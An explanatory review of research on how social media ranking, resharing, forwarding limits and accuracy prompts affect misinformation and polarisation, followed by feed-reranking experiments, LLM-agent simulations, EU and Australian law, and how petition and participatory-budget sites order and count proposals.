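Partisanship affects who shares what. During the 2017 French presidential election, accounts outside any political community posted 43% of the tweets collected but only 19% of the shares of fake news, according to *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*. Supporters of the conservative François Fillon accounted for 51% of those shares and supporters of the far-right Marine Le Pen for 22%. If most of the fake stories that spring favoured right-wing candidates, their supporters would have shared more of them even if everyone was equally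 careless, so these figures do not show that the right was more gullible.

Outrage could combine with any of these causes, because an angry reader may share a story without opening it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports a pattern on X that fits this idea. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets linking to unreliable sources and 46% for those linking to reliable ones. People responded to the unreliable tweets with fewer replies and more likes and retweets, which take one click. But inattention, habit and partisan loyalty would all produce the same pattern, so it does not show which of them matters most.

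Li and Gao think the ranking formula makes this worse. X adds up the predicted actions, so a tweet likely to get many retweets can rank highly even if few people are likely to reply. In their simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights either did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources or increased it. Holding back tweets whose predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold helped more. They found no loss of engagement, but the remedy relies on replies being a sign of thought. Angry replies have already helped ragebait spread on X, so a real platform that adopted this rule might show fewer false posts but more angry ones.

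People also decide how much attention to give stories, and a platform can influence this in unwanted ways. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) presents a model in which labelling only a few false stories can be worse than labelling none, because users then put more trust in unlabelled stories. Labels can work in practice, however. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that X's Community Notes reduced engagement with the posts they corrected.

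### Removing reshares

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), part of the 2020 election project with Meta, tested the share function by removing all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and opened fewer partisan news stories.

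Participants whose feeds had no reshares also knew less about the news at the end of the experiment. Resharing had evidently brought them accurate reports as well as false ones, and the experiment removed both. Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this loss of knowledge would extend to Facebook users in general. Political attitudes did not change, so the loss came with no measured reduction in polarisation.

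The experiment cannot show what would happen if Facebook abolished resharing for everyone. Participants stopped seeing reshares, but everyone else could still reshare stories, so the cascades continued. Without a share button, R would be close to zero, and most posts would reach only the author's own audience. False stories would spread much less, but so would warnings, eyewitness videos and corrections. Publishers with large followings would lose less reach than a local campaigner with forty friends.

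### Limits and prompts

WhatsApp has limited how widely users can forward messages. Until 2018 they could forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. After false rumours about kidnappers led to lynchings in India, the company lowered the limit to five chats there and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 it made five the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it began limiting messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards to one chat at a time. WhatsApp said that the number of these "highly forwarded" messages then fell by 70%.

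In the branching model, a limit like this reduces how many new viewers each share reaches. The 70% figure does not show what happened to false news, because WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages and so cannot tell a rumour from a public health notice. Nobody measured how much the limit reduced the spread of true news either. If Juul and Ugander's result for Twitter also holds for WhatsApp, a rule based on long chains would restrict popular true messages about as much as equally popular false ones. It would still block more false messages if they are more likely to become popular.

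Users can also get around the limit by forwarding a message several times. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) simulated the spread of messages through public WhatsApp groups and found that limits could slow a message considerably but would not stop a highly contagious one. A delay may still be useful because it gives fact-checkers time to respond.

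An *accuracy prompt* is meant to make people less likely to share false stories, without restricting anyone. For example, a platform might ask a user to judge whether an unrelated headline is true, so that they think about accuracy when they see the next one. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%, with much less effect on true ones.

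If real sharing also fell by 10%, a false story's R would drop from 0.9 to 0.81, and its average cascade from 10 posts to 5.3. For a story with an R of 0.5, the average cascade would shrink by only 9%. These calculations are optimistic because they assume that every viewer has recently seen a prompt and still responds to it. Most of the experiments used surveys to measure what people intended to share. In a field test that Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues ran on Twitter, a private message asking about one headline slightly improved the quality of the news sources that users shared over the next day. People who share out of habit or to help their party do much of the sharing, and they may ignore such prompts.

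In June 2020, Twitter restored some of the delay that the retweet button had removed. When people tried to retweet an article they had not opened, it began asking whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to retweet. It did not report whether the articles they decided not to share were false. Reading a convincing false article to the end may also make someone more eager to share it.

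A second change, shortly before the 2020 election, shows that adding a delay can have unwanted effects. Twitter opened a comment box whenever someone pressed the retweet button, to encourage people to add their own thoughts. Retweets and quotes together fell by 20%. Many of the added comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change that December. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that sharing fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. Visits to news sites also declined. A delay applied to every post can therefore favour one political side if the other side's supporters are less willing to take the extra step.

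Baribi-Bartov and colleagues propose targeting supersharers or limiting how often anyone can retweet. A daily limit would not affect most people, because the average member of their panel posted a political link only about once every three days. The average supersharer posted 15.9 a day, of which 2.8 led to fake news sites. A limit that cut all their political links equally would therefore remove nearly five others for every fake one, including some accurate reports that their followers might not see elsewhere. Only a field test could show whether supersharers would use their remaining retweets on the fake stories or on the rest.

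## Field tests of other ways to rank a feed

Testing a limit on retweets or a new ranking formula used to require the platform's cooperation. Researchers can now rewrite a feed inside the user's browser, or build their own feed on a network that allows it.

To reorder a feed, researchers ask participants to install a *browser extension*, a small program that runs inside Chrome or Edge. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the posts X has selected and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. This takes about three seconds. Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that a real experiment on X's ranking without the company's permission had been almost unattainable until now.

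Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, where people do most of their social media reading. Martin Saveski, who helped develop the method, told Makin of *Scientific American* that apps are technically harder to work with but that his team is exploring them. An extension also changes only what a few thousand people read, while everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking. If Clementson is right that much of the harm from ranking comes from people learning what to post, these experiments do not measure that harm.

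Bluesky lets any developer publish a custom feed and any user adopt it. A researcher who builds a custom feed controls every step, from the choice of candidate posts to their final order, and does not depend on the participant's browser. But Bluesky's users lean left, and a feed with a couple of thousand readers on a network of millions gives politicians no reason to change how they write.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

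Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgement of politicised facts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

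In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed the ten-day study. All identified as Democrats or Republicans and had feeds that were at least 5% political. Each took part in one of two parallel experiments, both with their own control group. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, and then the extension changed the feeds of a randomly chosen part of the group for seven. In the first experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it added extra hostile posts that were taken from other participants' feeds and matched the participant's own politics.

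| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the study (95% range) | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth when asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger when asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness when asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

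The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey after the study, so they were probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few probably gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

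Before the change, people saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. One treatment removed around 15 hostile posts a day and the other added around four, yet the effects were about equally large. Perhaps adding a hostile post has more effect than removing one. Nyhan and colleagues suspected something similar about like-minded content on Facebook. The ranges in the table are too wide to tell, since either true effect could be close to zero or above four degrees.

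The large Meta experiments found no effect on affective polarisation, and their results may differ from those of Piccardi and colleagues because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts according to who had written them, which cut uncivil posts by only about a tenth. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content and removed nine tenths of the hostile ones. Their participants also saw far more politics, which made up 32% of their feeds. Their result therefore applies to politically engaged people on X during an election campaign, and it covers one week.

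### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on more platforms. They invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms, selected three after a panel of judges assessed the entries, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. Each volunteer had either one of the five algorithms on all three platforms or the ordinary feeds. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

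| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
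| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which some people may not consider an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge is odd, since Add News was designed to increase it.

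There is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the average effect is real. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and ten independent outcomes have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The estimates for all five rankers pointed the same way, which helps, but the rankers shared a control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted all five estimates together. The similar result on X from Piccardi and colleagues is probably better support, because it came from different participants.

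The two studies are also compatible with the Meta results, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would have been too small for Nyhan and colleagues to detect.

The rankers slightly changed how long people used each platform. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Any change to a feed already perfectly tuned for time spent would reduce that time, so the gain on X suggests that its ranking was not perfectly tuned, at least for people on desktop computers. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit.

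People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow and could show them things they would rather not read. The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation almost as much as Add News, without a significant decline in experience. On these results, it looks like the best of the five, although the difference between it and Uprank Bridging was not statistically clear.

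### A new feed on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, focused on what people believe about each other. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed recent posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from very active accounts, and higher if they were constructive. Very active accounts were those that posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the top 1%.

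Such a correction can be small. The formula in their pilot multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was purely toxic, by 1.02 if it was purely constructive, and by a value in between if it was mixed. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scored 6.91 × 0.965 = 6.67, about the same as a purely constructive post with 690 likes. In the pilot, toxic posts made up 2.9% of Bluesky content but 4.3% of the top 250 posts when ranked by likes alone. The corrected formula reduced their share of the top 250 to 2.8%.

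In the experiment, the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and politics than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives an increase of 57.3% after the election. The diversified feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed in both periods.

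Most of the extra toxicity came from posts by strangers. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside a user's network were toxic, against 10.0% from within it. This supports designs that lower the scores of strangers' posts, as X's ranking does. The chronological feed in this study also drew on posts from across Bluesky, unlike the "following" feeds on other platforms. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how popular posts differ from ordinary ones than of what ranking adds to posts from accounts a user has chosen.

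Compared with people on the chronological feed, people on the engagement feed thought that their political group disliked the other side more, especially after the election. Unexpectedly, they also rated toxic political posts as about five points less acceptable to others on a 100-point scale, underestimating how much others accepted such posts. (Northwestern's press release mistakenly reports the opposite.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. Before the election, people on the engagement feed saw more toxic material than those on the chronological feed but gave lower estimates of how much Bluesky contained. Asking users what is in their feeds is therefore a poor substitute for recording it.

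The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. This is more encouraging than the decline in experience that Stray and colleagues found, but most Bluesky users had never depended on an engagement feed, and participants had to log in twice a day whether or not they enjoyed it. Of the 1,834 people who used their assigned feed at all, 1,475 completed the study, and completion rates did not differ significantly between the three groups.

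### What simulations add

None of these experiments could change the feed for a whole network and watch new connections form. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, did this with 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model. They based the users on respondents to an American election survey and gave each one a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed and half from widely reposted posts by accounts they didn't.

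The simulated network soon resembled the complaints about real ones. Only about 8% of links crossed party lines, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Users with more partisan views had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a company would accept:

- **A chronological selection of strangers' posts** spread attention more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. But the link between extreme views and popularity grew stronger, and the parties remained as separate as before.
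- **Favouring posts with few reposts** also spread attention more evenly, but less so, and it had no effect on the other two problems.
- **Showing more posts from the other party** changed little, because users still mostly engaged with their own side.
- **Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning** raised links across party lines from about 8% to 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan users. It also concentrated attention on a few posts with high scores.
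- **Hiding follower and repost counts** made users follow and repost more, but the problems remained.
- **Hiding biographies** had hardly any effect.

They conclude that the problems may come from how reposting builds the network. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover the accounts behind those posts, and those accounts become popular. They also say that the problems arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform had a simple one that filled half of each timeline with popular posts. The chronological version is better evidence for their claim, because it removed that algorithm and the parties remained just as far apart.

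This is compatible with the field experiments. The simulation measured who followed whom and who received attention, while Piccardi and Stray measured how people felt about the other party. A feed could make people slightly less hostile without changing whom they follow. Both the simulation and the experiments support ranking posts by their qualities over simply adding posts from the other side.

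The larger doubt is whether language models behave enough like people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated users often drift towards consensus in discussions where real users would keep arguing. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that posts written by models differ consistently from those written by people, and warns that these differences could bias simulations. According to *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Pagan and colleagues found that the differences were greatest in emotion and style. That is a serious weakness in a simulation meant to explain how anger spreads. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point, and note that such models are even harder to match to real data than older simulations.

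Researchers can check a simulation by repeating an experiment already done with people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets. Adding two or four news posts to each feed increased engagement with news, as a similar change had done in a study of real people, and by a similar amount relative to the news added. The most striking result, the effect of the posts' position, has no such comparison with people. News received 7.6% of the users' actions when two news posts were placed at random and 40.8% when the same two were near the top. The simulated users read all 40 posts at once, whereas people scroll, so position may affect them differently. The evidence supports using simulations only as Li and colleagues recommend, to choose which ideas to test on people.

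### Whether effects this small matter

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of affective polarisation to about the 49th. On the feeling thermometer, a gap of 55 degrees between the two parties would shrink to 53.5, a difference too small to notice in a conversation.

Researchers often make such numbers sound larger by converting them into years. The American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-degree effect with two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is correct, but four decades of growth at that rate adds up to 24 degrees, and the new feeds would reverse about a sixteenth of that. Nothing in the study suggests that they would reduce the gap by another 1.5 degrees in the next six months.

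A better argument is that a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it on. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, which found an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Most were single encounters, such as one exercise or conversation, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could repeat the encounters across a whole population. A much weaker effect on a hundred million people could matter more, particularly in close political disputes.

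Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. It would reach phones, users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. All of this is plausible, and Polish and Spanish parties have already changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking. But writers may learn to satisfy the classifier instead of becoming more civil. A campaigner who knew the rules could, for example, add a line of condemnation to a reasoned argument. About 10% of the posts that the software in the Bluesky study labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically in this way.

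It is also uncertain how much good reducing affective polarisation would do. Some political scientists think partisan dislike weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence, while others find little evidence of either. Participants in the six-month experiment became slightly less hostile but no less supportive of partisan violence. The small effects justify testing these rankings further and adopting those that have only minor drawbacks for users, but they give little reason to expect that new feeds would transform politics.

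### Who decides what is hostile

A platform that ranks "hostile" political posts lower makes an openly political judgement, and an error could reduce the reach of legitimate criticism. One of the eight attitudes on Piccardi's list is support for undemocratic candidates. In an election where each side calls the other's candidate a danger to democracy, classifying posts for this attitude means taking a position on a question that voters are being asked to decide. The rule that a post must show at least four attitudes protects people who express only one, such as a campaigner who opposes a compromise. The language model agreed with human judgement about as well as trained people agreed with each other, which shows that it applied the definition consistently but not that the definition is fair.

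Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself", and had only reduced the influence of extreme users. Yet the published formula scores political posts for toxicity and constructiveness, so part of the decision concerned content. The scoring software was also crude. It labelled as toxic a post that used swear words to praise someone for making a graphics program easier to use. The formula would not have lowered that post, because it lowered only political ones. The feed was also supposed to favour constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. This was partly because very active accounts, whose posts it lowered, wrote more constructive posts on average as well as more toxic ones.

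Diverse Approval ranks posts by what supporters of both parties would value, so it depends less on the researchers' idea of good behaviour. But in that experiment, a language model guessed what those supporters would value. Community Notes and the discussion tool Polis use the recorded judgements of real people.

Users could also choose how their own feeds are ranked. According to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of Stray's team are building open-source software that will let Bluesky users adopt or design such feeds. This largely removes the objection that someone else is deciding for them. But the people who spread most of the hostility may be the least likely to choose a calmer feed, and their posts would still reach everyone who does not choose one.

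### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer users at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on *profiling*, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's interests or behaviour. The Act does not require this version to be chronological or to be the default. A list of the most popular videos in a country would qualify, although it would still promote whatever gets the most engagement.

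The same platforms must assess at least once a year whether their design creates systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists changing the ranking algorithm as one such step. Changes made under this duty, which is also at issue in the Romanian TikTok case, can affect people who never open their settings. The company proposes a remedy, and the European Commission judges whether it is adequate. Field experiments could give both of them evidence. For example, a company that claimed a safer ranking would drive users away would have to explain why X users spent more time on the site in Stray's study.

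Australia has focused on the default feed. On 8 September 2026 its government published draft legislation for a "digital duty of care". Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Users who decline would see only posts from accounts they follow (Xinhua, *Australian PM announces opt-out laws for social media algorithms*, 2026). Xinhua reports a maximum fine of A$100 million, while Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports A$109 million.

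The law does not impose a chronological feed on anyone, although some descriptions present it as a switch to one. Pearlman reports that most experts would have preferred the algorithm to be off unless a user turned it on. Parliament voted for the law on 25 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), and the government says that it will take effect after 12 months. It is not yet known how many Australians will turn recommendations off. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, but they had found that setting for themselves, so the share may be higher when every user is shown the choice.

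Judging by the experiments, people who switch off the algorithm will probably see fewer angry posts from strangers. But switching it off on Facebook, Instagram and X did not measurably change the political opinions of people who were used to it, and on Facebook it brought more posts from untrustworthy sources. The change may make the most difference for new users, who have not yet followed the accounts an algorithm would have recommended. A choice of default does not change the ranking formula for people who keep their recommendations.

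## Ranking, counting and identity on petition, proposal and comment sites

A city council or parliament that opens a petition site must decide how to order the petitions, whether to show how many people have signed each one, and who may open an account. Social networks make the same decisions, usually with advertising revenue in mind. Public participation sites generally don't sell advertising, so if popularity lists and open accounts cause problems there too, the business model cannot fully explain them.

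*Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) compares eight participation tools used by governments or political organisations. Six let users sort proposals by number of approvals, and six let them put the newest first. The makers rarely explained why they chose a particular order. The order matters because few people can read every proposal. In 19 consultations that used four of these tools, the median number of proposals was 628 and the highest was 18,859.

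### A list of trending petitions

The UK government opened a petition site in August 2011. A petition needed 10,000 signatures to get an official response and 100,000 to qualify for a parliamentary debate. The site always showed the number of signatures and listed the most-signed petitions first by default. In March 2012 its designers added a homepage box listing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour.

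Hale, John and colleagues (2018), in *How digital design shapes political participation*, had been recording the signatures on every petition each hour since the launch, so they could treat the change as a natural experiment. The designers expected the box to bring in more signatures without affecting which petitions people signed. Instead, the total did not rise, and signatures became more concentrated on a few petitions.

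Hale and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly signatures were spread across petitions. It is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 if one petition gets them all. The coefficient rose from 0.85 to 0.92. A value of 0.85 would result if 15% of petitions shared all the signatures equally and the rest got none, and a value of 0.92 if only 8% did.

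A petition's place in the box also mattered. Relative to each petition's own average over the previous 18 hours, the top petition gained about 4 to 11 more signatures an hour than the second. The third gained slightly more than the fourth, but the second did no better than the third. The box had two columns, with the first and third petitions on the left, where people tend to look. A petition that has just reached first place may already be gaining signatures faster, but that would not explain why the left column did better.

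The change in concentration is harder to attribute entirely to the box. About 40% of active visits passed through the homepage, so Hale and colleagues calculated that the box could have raised the Gini coefficient by at most (1 − 0.85) × 0.40 = 0.06. The coefficient actually rose by 0.07. They conclude that almost everyone who saw the box was influenced by it, but note that the calculation is approximate and uses visits from a later period. A rise above the calculated maximum could also mean that something else contributed. For example, people were starting fewer new petitions in those months as the site lost its novelty.

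The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 before the change to 14 after it, although the data cover about eight months before and eleven after. Some petitions may therefore have qualified for a debate because of the box, while others lost signatures to them. The government's digital service knew how to test a design by showing different versions to randomly chosen visitors, but it did not test this change that way.

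### Why visible counts attract more votes

People may sign a popular petition because it is easy to find or because its popularity persuades them. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) separated these causes using 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight groups and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each group.

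In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order for each person, so only the download counts could make a difference. In all eight groups that saw the counts, popular songs did better and unpopular ones did worse than among people who saw no counts. In the second experiment, people who could see the counts also saw the songs sorted by downloads, and success became even more unequal.

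Success also became less predictable, because different songs took the lead in different groups. The songs most liked among people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. If petitions behave like songs, whether a petition collects many signatures depends partly on who happened to arrive first. The effect may be weaker in politics, where people often have firm opinions before they visit the site.

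False counts can have the same effect as real ones. In *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments, some on political subjects, on a news discussion site. They randomly gave some new comments a positive vote, gave others a negative vote and left the rest alone. The artificial positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the artificial negative votes, which had no lasting effect.

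According to MIT News, this herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, information technology or general news, and nobody has explained why. The site's users tended to vote positively, so results might differ on a site with harsher users. Still, the experiment suggests that a campaigner who arranges a few early votes can attract additional votes from other users.

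### Decide Madrid

Madrid's city council launched Decide Madrid in 2015, after protests against austerity had led to demands for more direct democracy. Anyone with an account could publish a proposal, and verified residents could support it. According to *Online platforms of public participation* (2020), a proposal had twelve months to win the support of 1% of eligible residents, or about 27,000 people. If it succeeded, the site put it at the top of the page for 45 days of debate, followed by a public vote. Democracy Technologies, a publication on civic software, reports that the council first set the threshold at 2% and lowered it when no proposal reached it.

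Users made 27,309 proposals between 2015 and 2019. Medialab Matadero (2019), a laboratory run by the city, found that only two had reached the threshold in three years. One called for a single ticket for all public transport and the other for a set of environmental policies.

Aragón, Bermejo and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy*, point out that both proposals had appeared on the day the site opened. No later proposal had reached even half the threshold. They suggest that the listing order was responsible. The site at first listed proposals by number of supporters, so the earliest ones filled the first page and gained more support there, while new ones were almost invisible.

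The council then adopted the "hot score" that Reddit used for news and discussion posts. In Reddit's original formula, a post's score rises with the logarithm of its votes and is higher the later it was posted. A post ranks level with one published 12.5 hours later that has a tenth as many votes. On that time scale, a proposal with 10,000 supporters would fall behind a new one with a single supporter after about two days (4 × 12.5 = 50 hours). This suits news, which people lose interest in quickly, but a Madrid proposal needed an average of 74 new supporters a day for a year.

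So the first order gave too much advantage to old proposals and the second gave too much to new ones, but no experiment tested how many proposals would have succeeded under a better order. The two winners also benefited from the publicity around the launch and concerned the whole city. Medialab Matadero found that many proposals duplicated each other or were really complaints or requests about one small area. A proposal to repair one street is unlikely to win 27,000 supporters wherever it appears in the list. Duplicates also split support. A search for "basuras" (rubbish) returned 273 proposals. The GovLab, a research group that evaluated the site for the council, recommended using machine learning to reduce duplication.

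Popularity also brought official attention. Under the city's rules, *Directrices para el ejercicio del derecho de propuesta*, officials report each month on whether the council has the power to carry out the five most-supported proposals. These reports help people whose proposals are already near the top, but others may wait a year without learning that the council lacks the power to carry out theirs.

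Winning enough support does not guarantee action. Democracy Technologies reports that many users felt the council ignored their contributions, and that only the participatory budget, in which residents choose projects for public money, had an established system for monitoring what happened next. The city government that took over in 2019 discarded 182 projects approved under its predecessor. A European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's equivalent of a petition, needs a million signatures. *With fewer than 10% answered* (Soler, 2025) reports that by August 2025 only 14 initiatives had reached that number, and 10 of 144 had received a response from the European Commission.

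### Other ways to sort and count

Madrid's software, Consul, now runs sites in many other cities. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) examined how some of these sites order proposals and used data from Munich to simulate the consequences. In 2025 Munich's residents submitted 1,043 proposals for a budget of €1 million. The city admitted 459 of them, and the 20 with the most likes went to a final vote.

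Munich lets users sort proposals by number of comments, which is easy to manipulate because one person can comment as often as they like. In 2026 a single account wrote about 40% of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account. The previous year, 69% of proposals received no comments, so even a few could move a proposal up the list.

In the simulation, 7,134 residents each arrived to support one proposal and then looked at others. When the list showed the newest or most-commented proposals first, only 7–8% of proposals got at least 49 views, Hausladen's minimum for fair exposure. A random order raised this to 98%. Hausladen's design, FairFeed, raised it to 100% by showing residents proposals on subjects they had said they cared about and moving up those that few people had seen. Residents also supported an average of 1.4 additional proposals with FairFeed, compared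 with about 0.7 with the other orders.

The evidence that random order works better than popularity lists is more convincing than the evidence that FairFeed works better than random order. The simulated residents preferred proposals on their chosen subject, and FairFeed was designed to show them such proposals, so it was almost certain to increase support. Real people may describe their interests badly. The Consul sites that Hausladen examined use random order by default, so the worst results apply only to users who choose a different order.

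Janssens and Van De Putte note that random order also has drawbacks: users may see many weak proposals and be unable to draw attention to a good one by approving it. But sorting by approvals can let one large group fill the top of the list. Suppose 60 people approve the same 20 proposals and 40 others approve a different 10. The majority's proposals will fill the first 20 places, although the minority is 40% of users. A proportional list would give the minority about four of the first ten places. LiquidFeedback, a tool for debating and voting on proposals, switched from approval counts to a proportional method after its developers ran into this kind of problem.

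The same difficulty arises when a city counts the final votes in a participatory budget. The usual method funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. If 60 of 100 voters support the projects in the north of a city and the other 40 support those in the south, the north can receive the whole budget. The *method of equal shares* gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. With a budget of €100,000, each voter has €1,000, so supporters of the northern projects can fund €60,000 worth of them and supporters of the southern projects €40,000 worth.

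Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, describe a version used in Winterthur, Switzerland, where 38 residents divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 cultural projects. The residents allocated part of the money by individual votes and part by the judgements of small groups. Each funded project had a receipt showing where its support came from. The receipts make the method easier to check, but it is still harder to explain than a simple count.

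### Delegated votes in the Pirate Party

Citizens who cannot read hundreds of proposals could also let someone they trust vote for them. Germany's Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and open government, adopted this system in 2010 through LiquidFeedback. Members could delegate their vote on one issue, a whole policy area or everything, and take it back at any time. A delegate could pass that vote on to someone else together with their own. Critics feared that a few *super-voters* would collect enough votes to control the party.

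In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed almost 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013. The proposal site they studied had 13,836 registered users, only 38 of whom ever held more than 100 delegations. Delegations became more concentrated over time, and fewer people delegated to each other.

The number of votes someone holds is a poor measure of their power. Suppose three people hold 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. Nothing can pass without the first person, who needs only one of the others, so the person with 4 votes has no more power than the person with 1. Kling and colleagues instead checked in each real vote whether a member had enough votes to decide the result, and whether the result would have been different without that member.

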